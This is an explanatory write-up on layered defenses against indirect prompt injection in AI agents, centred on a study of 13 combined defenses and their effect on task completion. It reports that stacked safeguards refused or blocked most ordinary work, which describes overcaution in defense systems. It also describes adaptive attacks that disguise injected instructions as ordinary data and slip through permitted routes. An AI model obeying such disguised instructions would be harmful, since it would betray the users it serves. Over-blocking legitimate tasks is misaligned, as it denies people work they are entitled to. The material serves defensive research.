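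An allow-list is in principle the best addition to a classifier because what it blocks doesn't depend on the wording that got past the classifier. If it covers every route out, it stops every attack that uses an unlisted server, but the classifier is still the only defense against attacks that go through a permitted service.

An average miss rate hides this all-or-nothing behavior. Suppose 5% of attacks use an open route through a permitted service and the classifier misses 10% of all attacks. If the layers failed independently, both would miss 0.5% of attacks. But attackers who know about such a route probably also write better emails. If the classifier misses 60% of theirs, both layers miss 3% of all attacks, six times as many. Until someone closes the route, an attacker who has found it can also keep trying new wordings against the classifier alone.

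Few experiments can settle how much the failures of these paired layers overlap. No attacks got past the combined defenses of Lan and colleagues or Bhagwatkar and colleagues, but in both tests at least one layer had already stopped every attack on its own. Such a test can't show whether the other layer would catch attacks that the first one misses.

### DefenseComposer: when more layers stop the work

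*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of 13 defenses against indirect injection. Nine change or filter the text the model receives, for example by adding markers, repeating the user's request or rewriting untrusted text. ToolFilter limits which tools the agent may use, and TaskShield checks each proposed tool call against the user's request. The remaining two, CommandSans and PromptArmor (the method, not the security company of the same name), clean the results that tools return.

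Chen and colleagues tested 66 setups: an undefended agent, each defense alone, and 52 combinations of two to four defenses. In the main experiment, each setup ran on 40 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 240 attacked ones, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model. Further tests with other models, attacks and repairs brought the total to 26,222 runs.

For three of the stacks, they also wrote attacks knowing the defenses and their order. The table shows the results as percentages. The last column gives the success rate of the same tailored attacks against an undefended agent.

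| Setup | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks, no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 80.0 | 13.3 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 50.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 5.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |

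The four-layer stack appeared to stop every fixed attack, but the agent completed only two of the 40 ordinary tasks with it in place. In the 240 attacked runs, the agent never made a tool call that could change anything, such as sending a message or editing a file, so there was little opportunity for misuse. In a second sample, twice as large, it completed a similar share of ordinary tasks, 6.3%.

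Tailored attacks succeeded in 8% of runs against both the four-layer stack and the pair of ToolFilter and Delimiters, which marks the boundaries of untrusted text. With 100 attacked runs per stack, that result is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, so a real difference could have gone unnoticed. Each stack also faced its own set of attacks, so the comparison with the undefended agent matters. By that measure, the four-layer stack reduced successful attacks the least, from 14% to 8%, while TaskShield and CommandSans reduced them from 44% to 11%.

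Chen and colleagues then had a model revise its attacks using feedback, with at most five attempts per task. It got past each of the three stacks on one task out of eight or ten. Many of its attacks looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details. The attack that beat the four-layer stack did not work when Chen and colleagues replayed it against the undefended agent. They explain that the model had fitted the attack to the text as the defenses altered it. Layers can therefore create a weakness that the agent didn't have without them.

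Three researchers examined the 38 ordinary tasks that the four-layer stack failed and attributed 30 of the failures to defenses interfering with each other. Six matched a failure that one defense caused alone, and two were unclear.

Some of the conflicts between defenses were simple. Spotlighting added a marker to the file number "3", and the agent then asked for a file that did not exist. Another task was to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans normally ignores text that short, but Spotlighting's markers made the title long enough for it to clean. It removed "Help" as a possible instruction, and the agent wrote only "me". In other tests, TaskShield blocked a message to the largest Slack channel because TaskShield had not received the membership lists that the agent used to find that channel.

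Several of these problems were fixable. Recording where each piece of cleaned text came from raised the four-layer stack's task completion from 5% to 35%, and fixed attacks still never succeeded. Chen and colleagues also distilled their findings into 11 rules and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use them to repair six pairs of defenses that the rules were not based on. Completion of ordinary tasks rose from 66.7% to 100% with the rules, and to 85.4% when Codex had only the source code. Each pair ran on only eight ordinary tasks, so the 100% is weaker evidence than it seems, and nobody reported testing the repaired pairs against adaptive attacks.

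Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar problem in their chatbot. When they tested its seven safeguards separately, 60% of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83%. Adding up the false alarms of separate layers can therefore underestimate how much a stack disrupts ordinary work.

Chen and colleagues' results also give some support to combining different kinds of defenses. Pairs that combined a text defense with a control on tools allowed an average of 1.7% of fixed attacks, compared with 7.1% for pairs of text defenses. The pairs contained different defenses, though, so part of the gap may reflect how strong each defense was alone.

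None of the 13 defenses restricts destinations. ToolFilter can remove the email tool, but when the task needs that tool, ToolFilter doesn't limit who can receive the email. TaskShield may refuse a message to a stranger, but that decision depends on whether it classifies the message as fitting the task, not on a list of permitted recipients. So Chen and colleagues did not test an input classifier together with an allow-list, and neither did Yang, or Alotaibi and Ahmed. A direct test of independence would run both checks on every attack and record both results, even when the first check blocks the attack. It would also need attacks that send data through permitted services, because a complete allow-list can miss only those.
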